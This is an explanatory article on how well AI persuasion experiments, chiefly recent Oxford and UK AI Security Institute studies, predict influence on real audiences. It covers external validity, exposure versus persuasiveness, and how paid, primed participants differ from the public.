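# How well AI persuasion experiments predict influence on real audiences

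## What an AI persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion research studies whether text from AI systems changes what people believe or do. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual method is a randomised experiment in which researchers recruit paid volunteers online, have a chatbot argue for a political position with some of them, and then compare that group's opinions with those of the rest. In the largest studies so far, volunteers who talked to a persuasive chatbot finished, on average, roughly ten points closer to its position on a 100-point scale.

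Those ten points are of interest mostly for what they might mean outside the survey panel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations (organised, usually hidden attempts to shift a public's opinions, often by a state) already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. This is open deployment, meaning the use of a persuasive system on people who were not recruited for research and are free to ignore it. How much of the measured effect carries over from the panel to the public is unsettled, and the answer depends in good part on exactly what the researchers measured.

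### One experiment, step by step

The same paper is a useful example because it is recent, large and careful. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion. Three experiments concerned political attitudes and the fourth charitable giving.

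The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid research. Participants were adults fluent in English and earned about £12 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who left before the conversation began or failed an engagement check, which a language model graded.

Each participant in the three attitude experiments then saw one of ten positions on UK policy and rated it by answering three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers is the person's starting attitude. Competitive debaters, who would later act as persuaders, had voted for the positions they expected to argue most convincingly. The researchers used those positions for everybody, so the ten were not a random sample of political issues.

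Software then randomly assigned each arriving participant to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things no one measured, so a later difference between them must come from the conversation or from luck, whose effect statistics can bound.

The chat lasted two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants could leave after the second turn. The median political conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by supplying information because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

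Afterwards the participants answered the same three questions again. People's answers drift even without persuasion because they get tired, reconsider, or click a slightly different spot, so the change in a person's answers doesn't measure persuasion alone. The people who chatted about a neutral topic are the control group. They went through the same routine without the persuasion, so their answers show how much drift to expect. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' final attitudes, adjusted for where each person started.

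As an invented example, suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the control group ends at 42 and the AI group at 56. The AI group rose by 16 points, but 2 of those would have come without any argument, so the treatment effect is 14 percentage points. In practice, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the final attitude from the starting attitude, the issue, the group and the number of chats the person had already done. The regression also allowed for differences between individual persuaders and participants.

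A percentage point here is one step on the agreement scale. A 14-point effect is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. It would appear if everyone shifted by 14 points, or if about one person in seven moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move.

### What came out

To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in every group except the laypeople.

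| Persuader | Preparation | Points above control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 laypeople, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | about 16 hours of paid preparation, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
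| AI | a prompt to argue with information | 13.9 |

The estimated gap between AI and humans depends slightly on how the experiments are pooled. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points in one model and 6.0 in another. AI stays ahead in both, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in some conversations to roughly the debaters' reply length and pace. The debaters had been writing about 54 words per reply and taking about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The unconstrained AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the constrained AI's lead was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained conversations lasted as many turns as the unconstrained ones, so people leaving early does not explain the difference.

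The most likely explanation is the volume of claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across all 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Whether the claims were true mattered less. This is a correlation, and the paper leaves open why more claims persuade more. The 13.9 points measure the effect of presenting roughly 1,800 words of argument, spread over six replies, to a person who reads enough of it to answer.

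The result looks solid as a measurement of what happened in these sessions. Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of matched participants left before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, dropout was lower in the AI and control groups than in the human ones, which could distort the comparison, but the AI's lead over the human persuaders held up under worst-case assumptions about the missing participants. It is harder to rule out that participants may guess what the researchers want and go along with it. Comparison with a neutral chat does not fully remove this problem, because only the persuaded group was given a position to agree with. The best evidence against this explanation is that a small part of the effect was still detectable months later, when politeness towards a chat partner should have worn off.

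### How typical the result is

A year earlier, an overlapping team ran a much larger experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. It used the same basic procedure. Participants recruited on Prolific took a short writing test, answered three attitude questions, chatted for two to ten turns, and then answered the same three questions again. In this experiment, they also had to explain their view in writing before the chat.

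The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, so the 2026 figure is high but not unusually so. The main purpose was to find out what changes the size of the effect. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Further training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size and different only in their later training, produced effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points.

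One comparison in the levers experiments deserves more attention from anyone predicting the effects of deployment. Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41 per cent) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52 per cent) with GPT-4.5. Reading the message alone therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, though these readers were still study participants with the text in front of them.

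*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, which makes results from different scales comparable. The pooled g was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

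That figure compares AI with human persuaders, not with people who saw no persuasive message, so it cannot show that AI fails to persuade, though readers sometimes take it that way. If humans and machines both moved people by ten points, g would be zero. One of the included papers, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Messages from a model slightly shifted Americans' support for policies such as an assault weapon ban, and messages from laypeople did about as well.

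The age of the evidence accounts for some of the remaining gap with the 2026 result. The literature search ended in May 2025, the models go back to GPT-3, and 7 of the 12 estimates come from static messages. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several factors together, they found that interactive chats favoured the AI more than single messages did. This is weak evidence at most, because they fitted five factors to twelve data points and warn that the model may be overfitted.

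The meta-analysis shows most clearly that its studies have little in common. About 76 per cent of the variation between estimates was beyond what sampling error would produce, partly because the studies measured different things as "persuasion". Some researchers measured attitude change on a five-point scale and others measured policy support on a 101-point scale. One team recorded how often people went along with the persuader in a quiz, and another asked about intentions. Another had people rate how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed, which they could do without changing their own views. Only one of the twelve estimates is based on something people did. Converting the results to g puts them in the same units, but a single figure for "how persuasive AI is" still combines different quantities.

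### Would it hold elsewhere?

An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference observed among the people studied, and external validity if the conclusion also holds for other people. Random assignment does much to ensure internal validity but does not, by itself, improve external validity.

Political methodologists break external validity into four questions. Would the result hold for other people, for other treatments (here, other messages), for other outcomes and in other settings? In symbols, an experiment estimates the quantity on the left, while the person worried about deployment wants the one on the right:

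$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[Y(T{=}1,c)-Y(T{=}0,c)\right] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[Y^*(T^*{=}1,c^*)-Y^*(T^*{=}0,c^*)\right]$$

$P$ is the group of people, $T$ is the treatment (1 for those who get it, 0 for those who do not), $Y$ is the outcome, $c$ is the setting and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Stars mark the versions in the target, which is the situation we want to predict. The two numbers can differ because of any starred item, and the starred items are undefined until someone specifies the target. No experiment is valid for every target. For example, the same study could be a decent guide to only one of these: a chatbot that answers voters' questions on a party's website, or a network of fake accounts replying to strangers.

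In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This suggests that the lead holds across different groups, but it is less informative about the size of the 13.9-point effect, which a forecast of public influence needs. The AI and human effects could both shrink while the gap between them stayed the same. If age or education changes the effect and the sample's mix differs from the public's, analysts can reweight the data to match, but only for traits that they have measured and that vary within the sample. Everyone in these samples had chosen to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

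The effect of an AI's messages depends on how they are produced and delivered. In the levers results, the effect changed by several points with the prompt, the later training and the choice between a chat and a static text. With the slowed-down AI, it also changed with length. An operator whose bot writes two sentences under a social media post is delivering a different treatment from the ones in these experiments. The treatment also varies within a single experiment. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that each participant's replies affect what the chatbot writes next. In transcripts from an earlier study, where a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed it as naive or too trusting of official sources. An average effect includes such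 participants but doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

The standard outcome measure is a rating given minutes after the argument ends, but a campaign or hostile state usually wants a vote, a refusal, a donation, or a belief that lasts for months. Wardle and colleagues object that most of the field defines persuasion as short-term attitude change in a before-and-after survey, whereas communication scholars have long included behaviour and lasting changes in belief. Their objection fairly describes the field, though the 2026 team also used a real-money donation task and a survey months later.

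The hardest problem is the setting, meaning the features that don't vary within the experiment. Education varies among participants, so reweighting can account for differences in education between them and a real audience. But nobody included in the analysis was free to ignore the message from the start, and no statistical adjustment can recover the effect of something that was the same for everyone. Estimating that effect requires another experiment or outside data.

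This feature of the design is called forced exposure, because participants must read, watch or answer the persuasive message to complete the study. Chat experiments use a fairly mild form of it. In the levers experiments, participants could leave with their fixed fee after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the discussion engaging, which is probably right. But these people had already signed up, passed a writing test and set the time aside, so one more reply took very little effort. The researchers acknowledge that it remains unclear how far people will keep up demanding political conversations with AI outside a survey.

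Generalizing the direction of a persuasion effect to other settings requires much weaker assumptions than generalizing its size. The evidence for the direction is also good. Across hundreds of issues and many models, people who have the conversation move, on average, towards the chatbot's side. But a 13.9-point effect could be 10 points in one setting and close to zero in another without any of the experiments being wrong.

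The researchers settled a number of things in advance that an operator in open deployment would have to win, or leave to chance:

- Software put a persuader in front of every participant. An operator has to find people, get past the checks that platforms and messaging services use against unwanted accounts, and be noticed.
- Participants had to answer at least twice. A member of the public can delete the message unread, or read it and say nothing.
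- The researchers picked the issue and kept the conversation on it. Elsewhere people bring up their own subjects, and may have no interest in the operator's.
- The session had a start, strict turn-taking and a timeout after four minutes of silence, all of which favour a conversation that gets somewhere. A chat on a phone competes with everything else on the phone.
- Each conversation had one persuader and no opponent. A real campaign has rivals, and they reply.
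- Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a machine. A real audience may suspect it and discount what they read, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labels identifying messages as AI-generated have not so far weakened them.
- The second rating came straight after the last message. Elections and other decisions come when they come.
- The average covers people who had the conversation. An operator's results also depend on everyone who never had it.

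## From an effect on participants to an effect on a population

Long before chatbots existed, experiments on persuasion found large effects while studies of real campaigns found small ones. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, attributed much of this difference to who hears the message. In an experiment, every participant hears it, including people who would never have sought it out, whereas a campaign mostly reaches people who choose to listen, many of whom already agree.

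Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, lists respectable studies with opposite conclusions. One found that campaigns clearly persuade, while another concluded that sizable effects were very unlikely. Similarly, one found that effects fade quickly, while another found that the media can change opinion durably. Druckman accepts that each conclusion fits its own study, but the studies differ in their speakers, audiences, messages, outcomes and settings. He wants researchers to state which of these they examined and which they held constant. AI persuasion experiments hold exposure constant, at or near 100 per cent of the people whose opinions they compare.

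### Receiving and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "among those who":

$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receives}) \times P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{receives})$$

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply these steps to chatbots and argue that almost all research on political persuasion by language models measures only acceptance. Campaigns have to win people's attention before they can persuade anyone, and they spend heavily on advertising, phone banks and doorstep visits to do it.

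In one of their experiments, 5,198 people recruited on Prolific either talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Another experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer chatbot with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

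So the two methods were about equal at the acceptance step, and a campaign choosing between them should mostly care about reception. An advertisement can play during something a person has already decided to watch, but exposure to a chatbot requires engagement as well as a message on the screen. Engagement is a person's choice to reply to the persuader or converse with it. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to them. They expected that risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

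The two probabilities in the equation may not be independent. People who follow politics closely receive a lot of political messages and often have settled views. If the people most likely to receive a message are the least likely to accept it, the acceptance rate in a sample of the whole population will overstate the rate among the people a campaign reaches.

### The persuasion rate

Researchers who study real campaigns often have the opposite problem. They can see how a whole town voted but not what the message did to the people who received it. In a 2010 survey of the evidence, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow compared such studies by means of a statistic called the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, give it as:

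$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

$T$ is the group of places or people that had access to the message, and $C$ is the rest. In each group, $y$ is the share who do what the persuader wants and $e$ is the share who receive the message. The term $y_0$ is the share who would have done it without any message.

In an invented example, a cable channel that supports one party is available in some towns but not others. Where it is available, 25 per cent of people watch it and 42 per cent vote for the party. Elsewhere, 5 per cent still manage to watch it and 41 per cent vote for the party. Availability therefore raises viewership by 20 percentage points and the party's vote by one point, or five extra votes per hundred extra viewers. About 41 per cent of people would have voted for the party regardless, so the channel could not have won their votes. Dividing the 5 per cent by the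 remaining 59 per cent gives a persuasion rate of 8.5 per cent.

A one-point change in the vote and a persuasion rate of 8.5 per cent describe the same events. Someone who hears only one of these figures could easily misjudge how powerful the channel is.

The answer also depends heavily on how many people were exposed, which researchers often have to assume. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, reports a persuasion rate for donations of 0.94 per cent on the assumption that the rhetoric reached its whole potential audience. If it reached only a tenth, the same change in donations implies a rate of about 9.45 per cent.

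Jun and Lee make the more basic objection that the statistic $f$ does not, in general, measure the persuasion rate for any population. They define that rate as the chance that someone acts as the persuader wants after receiving the message, given that the person would not have done so otherwise. The first fraction in $f$ describes only people whose exposure depends on availability, such as those who watch the channel if their cable company offers it and not otherwise, while $1-y_0$ describes everybody. Because $f$ combines the two, it can exceed 100 per cent. If the party's vote in the invented towns had risen by 20 points, as much as viewing did, $f$ would be 169 per cent.

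Jun and Lee instead calculate the range of values consistent with the data. They assume that availability is effectively random, that it never discourages people from watching, and that the message never drives a supporter away. In the invented towns, the persuasion rate for the whole population could then be anything from 1.7 to 100 per cent. The upper limit is useless because three-quarters of people don't watch even where they can, and the data don't show how they would react. AI persuasion experiments have the opposite gap, since they show how people react when paid to have the conversation but not which of them would have had it unpaid.

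### A formula for the population

Forecasting a campaign's effect requires running the persuasion-rate calculation backwards. The forecast starts with the effect among the exposed, which is the average change the message causes in people who receive it. From that it derives the population effect, which is the average change across everyone the persuader wanted to influence, including those the message never reached.

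For each person $i$, $\tau_i$ is how far the message would move that person's attitude, and $D_i$ is 1 if the person receives the message and 0 if not. The campaign changes the person's attitude by $D_i\tau_i$, which is zero for anyone who doesn't receive the message. The population effect is the average of $D_i\tau_i$ over everybody.

Nobody knows these values for individuals, so the practical course is to sort people into groups, ideally by something that affects both whether they engage and how far they move. In group $g$, a share $x_g$ receives the message and those who receive it move by $\tau_g$ on average. If the group makes up a share $s_g$ of the population, and a fraction $r_g$ of its immediate effect is still present on the day that matters, then:

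$$\text{population effect}=\sum_g s_g\,x_g\,\tau_g\,r_g$$

In words, multiply group share, exposure, effect among the exposed and retention for each group, and add up the results.

The formula rests on some assumptions. It leaves out people who hear the argument second-hand, and it treats the campaign as a single contact with each person. It also compares the message with no message. But a conversation with a chatbot may replace an hour of partisan television, in which case the net effect could be smaller or even reversed. Hackenburg and colleagues list this displacement among the effects researchers still need to measure.

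A tempting shortcut is to take the average effect from an experiment and multiply it by the average engagement rate. To see when this works, set retention aside and write $\bar{x}=\sum_g s_g x_g$ for average exposure and $\bar{\tau}=\sum_g s_g\tau_g$ for the average effect. Then:

$$\sum_g s_g x_g\tau_g=\bar{x}\,\bar{\tau}+\sum_g s_g(x_g-\bar{x})(\tau_g-\bar{\tau})$$

The last sum is the covariance of exposure and effect. Multiplying out its two brackets gives $\sum_g s_g x_g\tau_g$ plus three terms that add up to $-\bar{x}\bar{\tau}$. These cancel the product in front, so the equation holds.

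The shortcut keeps $\bar{x}\bar{\tau}$ and drops the covariance. This causes no error if engagement is unrelated to how easily people are persuaded. If the groups that engage most are the hardest to persuade, the covariance is negative and the shortcut overstates the population effect. It understates the effect if the campaign mainly reaches people who are easy to persuade.

### An invented campaign

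Suppose someone releases a persuasive chatbot in a country of 1,000,000 adults. Some are aligned (they already share the persuader's position), some are indifferent (they have no firm view), and the rest are opposed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Adults | Share who engage | People who engage | Average effect, points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 300,000 | 3% | 9,000 | 2 | 18,000 |
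| Indifferent | 400,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 |
| Opposed | 300,000 | 0.2% | 600 | 6 | 3,600 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1.16% | 11,600 | 3.24 | 37,600 |

An experiment that made a representative sample talk to the chatbot would find an average effect of 5.6 points (30 per cent of 2, plus 40 per cent of 8, plus 30 per cent of 6). People who choose to talk to it move only 3.24 points on average, because more than three-quarters of them are aligned and have little room to move. Averaged over the whole population, the effect is 0.0376 points.

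The shortcut multiplies 5.6 points by 1.16 per cent to get about 0.065 points, which is 73 per cent too high. The covariance of about −0.027 accounts for the difference.

On a 100-point scale, 37,600 points is equivalent to 376 people moving from one end to the other, or to 376 more supporters if the points stood for percentage points of public support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later, which would leave about 53 of the 376. The date makes a big difference. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, which would leave about 213. Using one retention figure for everybody also assumes that aligned, indifferent and opposed people all drift back at the same speed.

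Nearly half of the movement happens among people who already agreed with the persuader. This may be useful to a campaign that wants donations or turnout, but it does little for one that wants converts, since a supporter who moves from 85 to 87 on the scale adds no vote. The indifferent and opposed groups together account for the equivalent of 196 people before the effect fades and about 27 after.

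The total also depends a good deal on who has the 11,600 conversations. Without the chatbot becoming any more persuasive, the total would rise from 376 to about 650 if the operator could spread the conversations evenly over the population, and to 928 if they were all with indifferent people.

Another assumption in the table is that the chatbot has the same six-point effect on opposed people who choose to talk to it as on opposed people in general. The 0.2 per cent who engage may be unusually open-minded, or they may want an argument. Researchers can't tell which from an experiment in which everyone talks to the chatbot. Splitting the groups further helps only if researchers have measured the trait that affects both people's willingness to talk and how easily they are persuaded.

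### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Multiplying every engagement rate in the table by ten would multiply the result by ten, and so would multiplying every effect by ten. An average effect of 56 points is hardly conceivable, but some messages do reach ten times as many people as others. Ben Tappin, a co-author of both large Oxford experiments, turned this observation into a general argument in the 2025 paper *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He objects that most research on digital propaganda and advertising shows people a message and measures how far their views move, as if that were enough to determine the message's influence.

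Tappin grants that reach and persuasiveness both matter in principle. But he argues that audiences differ far more in size than messages do in persuasiveness. The most widely seen messages often have an audience dozens or even hundreds of times the usual size, while even a very persuasive message rarely outdoes an average one by anything like that factor. So an average message with a huge audience will usually have more impact than a highly persuasive message with an average audience.

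The reasoning is easy to check with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

$$\log(\text{impact})=\log(\text{people reached})+\log(\text{average effect})$$

Whichever varies by larger multiples between messages, audience size or persuasiveness, will account for more of the differences in their total impact. Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and moves each of them by one point, for a total of 10,000 points. Making it three times as persuasive would raise the total to 30,000, while giving it a hundred times the audience instead would raise the total to 1,000,000.

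Experiments on AI fit the part of Tappin's argument that concerns persuasiveness. The AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues was about three times as persuasive as randomly chosen laypeople. That is a large gap by the standards of persuasion research, but a layperson could match the AI's total effect by reaching three times as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Tappin's argument when they discuss what might limit AI's influence.

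### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) asked whether misinformation on social media explained the low uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. They estimated the impact of 13,206 vaccine-related links, defining impact as a link's exposure combined with its persuasive influence.

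Testing every link on people would have been impractical, so Allen and colleagues ran experiments with 18,725 participants in total and used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to the full set of links. The website VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of a story's harm to vaccination intentions was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health.

They then compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories that still encouraged doubts about vaccines. The first group would include a made-up post about microchips in the vaccine, and the second an accurate report about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the project was based, the unflagged stories were less persuasive but far more people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*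 reports that their total impact was 46 times that of the flagged misinformation.

If unflagged stories did less damage per view than flagged stories but 46 times as much in total, people must have seen them more than 46 times as often. A study that compared only the effect per view would have wrongly ranked the flagged stories as more damaging overall.

The 46-fold figure is still an estimate, and it depends on headlines working on Facebook roughly as they did in the experiments, where participants had agreed to look at them. It could also suffer from the covariance problem. If the people who saw sceptical stories most often had already decided against the vaccine, the stories had less effect than multiplying reach by average effect would suggest. The comparison between the two kinds of content is more reliable than the estimate of absolute damage, because some of these errors would affect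 both kinds. In an exploratory calculation, the same team estimated that vaccine-sceptical content prevented up to 3 million vaccinations. That estimate also depends on how closely people's actions match their intentions.

### Where the argument for reach runs out

Reach varies enormously, but a persuader can't necessarily choose it. Some posts reach a vast audience, but most don't, and often nobody can tell in advance which will. A charity with a mailing list of 50,000 people has a more or less fixed reach, so it can gain more by improving its message than by hoping for an audience a hundred times larger.

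Messages that reach more people can also be less persuasive. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012), people watched either a video advertisement for a product or a placebo advertisement for something else, then answered questions about whether they intended to buy the product. The advertisements with more views did less to raise intention to buy. This negative link is across messages, while the one in the invented campaign is across people, but the consequence is similar. Someone who multiplies the reach of the most-watched advertisement by the effect of an average one will overestimate its impact. Tappin's conclusion would fail, though, only if persuasiveness fell about as fast as reach rose, which would be a very steep decline.

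The trade-off is sharper for chatbots because holding a conversation takes more effort than reading a post. In the levers experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If the two audiences were equally easy to persuade, the message would have a larger total effect if a little over one and a half times as many people read it as held the conversation. That is a low threshold, since reading 200 words takes about a minute.

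Making text cheaper to produce does not by itself change who reads it. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, and most people to keep consuming little political news. This is a forecast in a preprint, but it is consistent with the invented example, where most of the conversations are with people who already agree.

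Unlike an outside operator, a company that runs a popular chatbot would not have to find an audience if it wanted to favour one side, because users start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company's reach would be large and fairly fixed, so even a small change in its model's responses on an issue could matter. An average shift of a tenth of a point across 100 million users adds up to 10 million points, about 266 times the total in the invented campaign.

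## How paid and prepared participants differ from a public that can walk away

Forecasts of a campaign's influence usually use effects measured in captive samples, where researchers pay or require participants to stay with the message. Most of these samples are also primed, because the study gets participants thinking about their opinion on the issue, or at least draws their attention to it, before the persuader begins.

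Paid and prepared participants could mislead a forecaster in three ways. People who volunteer may be unusually easy or hard to persuade (selection). The study's preliminaries may change how they react to an argument (preparation). And they may report a change of mind that hasn't happened, because they think the researcher wants one (compliance). Compliance would inflate the measured effect, but it seems small. Selection and preparation can raise or lower the measured effect, and some of the pressures that researchers have measured make effects look smaller.

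### Who is still there when the chat begins

A participant's answers count only if that person joins a panel, accepts the study, passes any engagement check and stays to the final question. Researchers have studied the first of these steps most. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 survey experiments with replications and found that results from representative national samples mostly matched those from convenience samples, such as volunteers recruited online. This was partly because the treatments tended to have similar effects on different subgroups, such as younger and older people or Democrats and Republicans. When effects are similar across groups, a sample with too many graduates still gives roughly the right average effect.

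That is reassuring about demographics, but everyone in both groups of each comparison had agreed to take a survey, so the comparison can't show how people who refuse would have reacted. Willingness to talk to a persuader could affect how people react even if age and education don't.

Many panel members also take surveys often, which may make effects look smaller. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, cite earlier comparisons in which experienced participants showed smaller treatment effects than newcomers.

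Participants' interest in AI probably has the opposite effect, making chatbots look more persuasive than they would be with the general public. Referees for *Nature* raised this point about *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In an exchange the journal later published, one referee argued that a person willing to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most people, and that real campaigns also face distraction, cynicism and reluctance. Lin and colleagues agreed and added a passage to the paper saying that people who join panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than people who don't.

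Their data partly support the concession. Participants who trusted AI more were persuaded more, and those more involved in politics were persuaded less, although the effect was still detectable among the distrustful and the highly involved. If people who trust AI are more likely to sign up for studies of it, which is plausible, the sample overstates the average effect on the public. The direction of the bias from political involvement depends on the audience. For example, a panel of people who follow politics closely would understate the effect on people who rarely think about it.

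Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two referees who signed their review, suspected that everyday use of chatbots might account for part of the effect. Lin and colleagues therefore asked participants in Canada and Poland how regularly they used them. In Canada, regular users were persuaded somewhat more, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). In Poland there was little sign of a link (p = 0.65). Lin and colleagues concluded that chatbot use was not a key influence on the results, which is a fair reading of the Polish data but slightly generous for the Canadian data.

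Another referee asked about people who left during the conversation, since those who stayed may be the ones who get along with chatbots. In the US election experiment, 2,457 people completed the opening questions and 2,306 finished. Lin and colleagues replied that people were no more likely to leave the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris than the one supporting Donald Trump. This supports the comparison between the two chatbots, but it doesn't show that the people who left were as persuadable as those who stayed, because both chatbots were trying to persuade.

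The 151 people who left were about 6 per cent of those who started. If none of them would have changed their views, an average effect of three points would fall to about 2.8, so departures during the study can't have distorted the result much. But far more people decided not to take part, and the dropout figures don't cover them.

### What the preliminaries do

Asking participants to rate the issue beforehand may change how much the argument persuades them. Comparing them with a control group doesn't correct for this, because the control group gives the same rating but never hears the argument.

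Researchers have proposed three ways that asking for people's opinions before the message as well as after it might change the measured effect. People may want to look consistent and stick to their first answer, which would shrink the effect. The repeated question may reveal what the study is about and encourage them to go along with it, which would enlarge the effect. Or the first question may bring to mind considerations that could help or hurt the persuader.

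Researchers can test whether asking a question before the message changes the measured effect by randomising who gets the opening question as well as who gets the message. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston did this with six experiments in 2021 and found no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test, with six experiments and 13,163 American adults from three survey panels, and found that asking the question beforehand made effects slightly but consistently smaller.

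Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking participants' views beforehand in most cases, because knowing where each person started removes a great deal of noise. The earlier team estimates that a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people to reliably detect a modest effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), while one that asks before and after needs 200 to 600. This gain in precision is usually worth losing a little of the effect.

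The best available evidence suggests that the opening question makes the measured effect of AI persuasion slightly too small. But this evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of brief treatments, such as a statement that foreign aid takes up about 1 per cent of the US federal budget. A 14-minute conversation gives people more time both to forget their first answer and to defend it.

Some studies, including the levers experiments, also have participants explain their view in writing. This might commit people to their position, and it gives the chatbot something specific to rebut. The explanations probably did little to make the chatbot more persuasive, since tailoring the argument to the individual barely helped in the levers experiments. We can't tell how large any commitment effect was because everyone had to write an explanation.

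In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues asked participants to name the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the chatbot then addressed it. Nai and Vargiu, who refereed the paper, wondered whether this made people more resistant and the estimates conservative. Another referee pointed out that people often have their firmest opinions on the issues they care about most. Lin and colleagues accepted that an assigned topic might have produced larger effects.

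Other parts of the preparation favour the persuader. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that they should be open and honest. The AI then argued for a candidate. A voter who gets a text message from a candidate's chatbot receives no such assurance and has good reason to suspect that the campaign wants something.

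The instruction to take part is probably an even larger advantage. Participants know a researcher will look at their answers, and they expect payment for doing the task properly. Somebody reading the same message at a bus stop might take in a third of it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues varied this instruction, so there is no estimate of how many points of the measured effect depend on it.

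### Saying what the researcher wants to hear

When participants do what they think the researcher wants, methodologists call the result an experimenter demand effect. The concern dates to psychology laboratories in the 1960s, where researchers met their subjects in person and could reveal what they hoped to find through a look or a tone of voice.

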